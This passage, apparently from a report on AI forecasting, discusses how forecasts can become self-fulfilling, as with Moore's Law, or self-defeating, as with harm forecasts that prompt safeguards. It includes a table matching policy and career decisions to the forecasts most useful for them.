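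Forecasts also affect investment. Moore's Law began in the 1960s as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry's official roadmaps later used it as a baseline, and companies, investors and governments planned their research and spending around it. Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if its chips improved more slowly than the law predicted. This is probably the best-documented case of a graded forecast guiding decisions, although it's from outside AI and the forecast came true partly because people acted on it.

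The same could happen with AI. If investors believe that time horizons will double every four months, they may pay for the computers that make it happen. A near AGI date can also attract money and talent, while a distant one may make regulators complacent. Forecasts of harm can instead help prevent what they predict. If a forecaster gives a major AI-assisted attack a 40% chance and a government then builds a safeguard that prevents it, her score will suffer even though her forecast was useful. Organisers can partly correct for this by asking about the capability as well as the harm, since a safeguard may stop the attack without making AI any less capable.

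### Which forecast for which decision

| Decision | Time needed | Most useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a finished model | Days or weeks | Hardly any, as measurements of the model itself matter most |
| Stronger security or monitoring at an AI company | Months to two years | Yearly probabilities for the specific dangerous capability |
| A law or a testing agency | Several years | Dates for several thresholds, with ranges |
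| Help for workers whose jobs AI takes over | Years to set up, months to expand | Task shares and adoption, checked against job losses and wages |
| A career or a long research programme | A decade or more | A range of AGI dates, with the steps expected before it |
| General technical expertise in government | Several years | None, as it is worth having in any scenario |

The row on workers combines two decisions with different needs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages before they expand retraining or unemployment benefits, but the systems that deliver this help must already exist by then. If AI took over a large share of office work within a year, a government that had waited for the first job losses before drafting its laws would have no system to expand.
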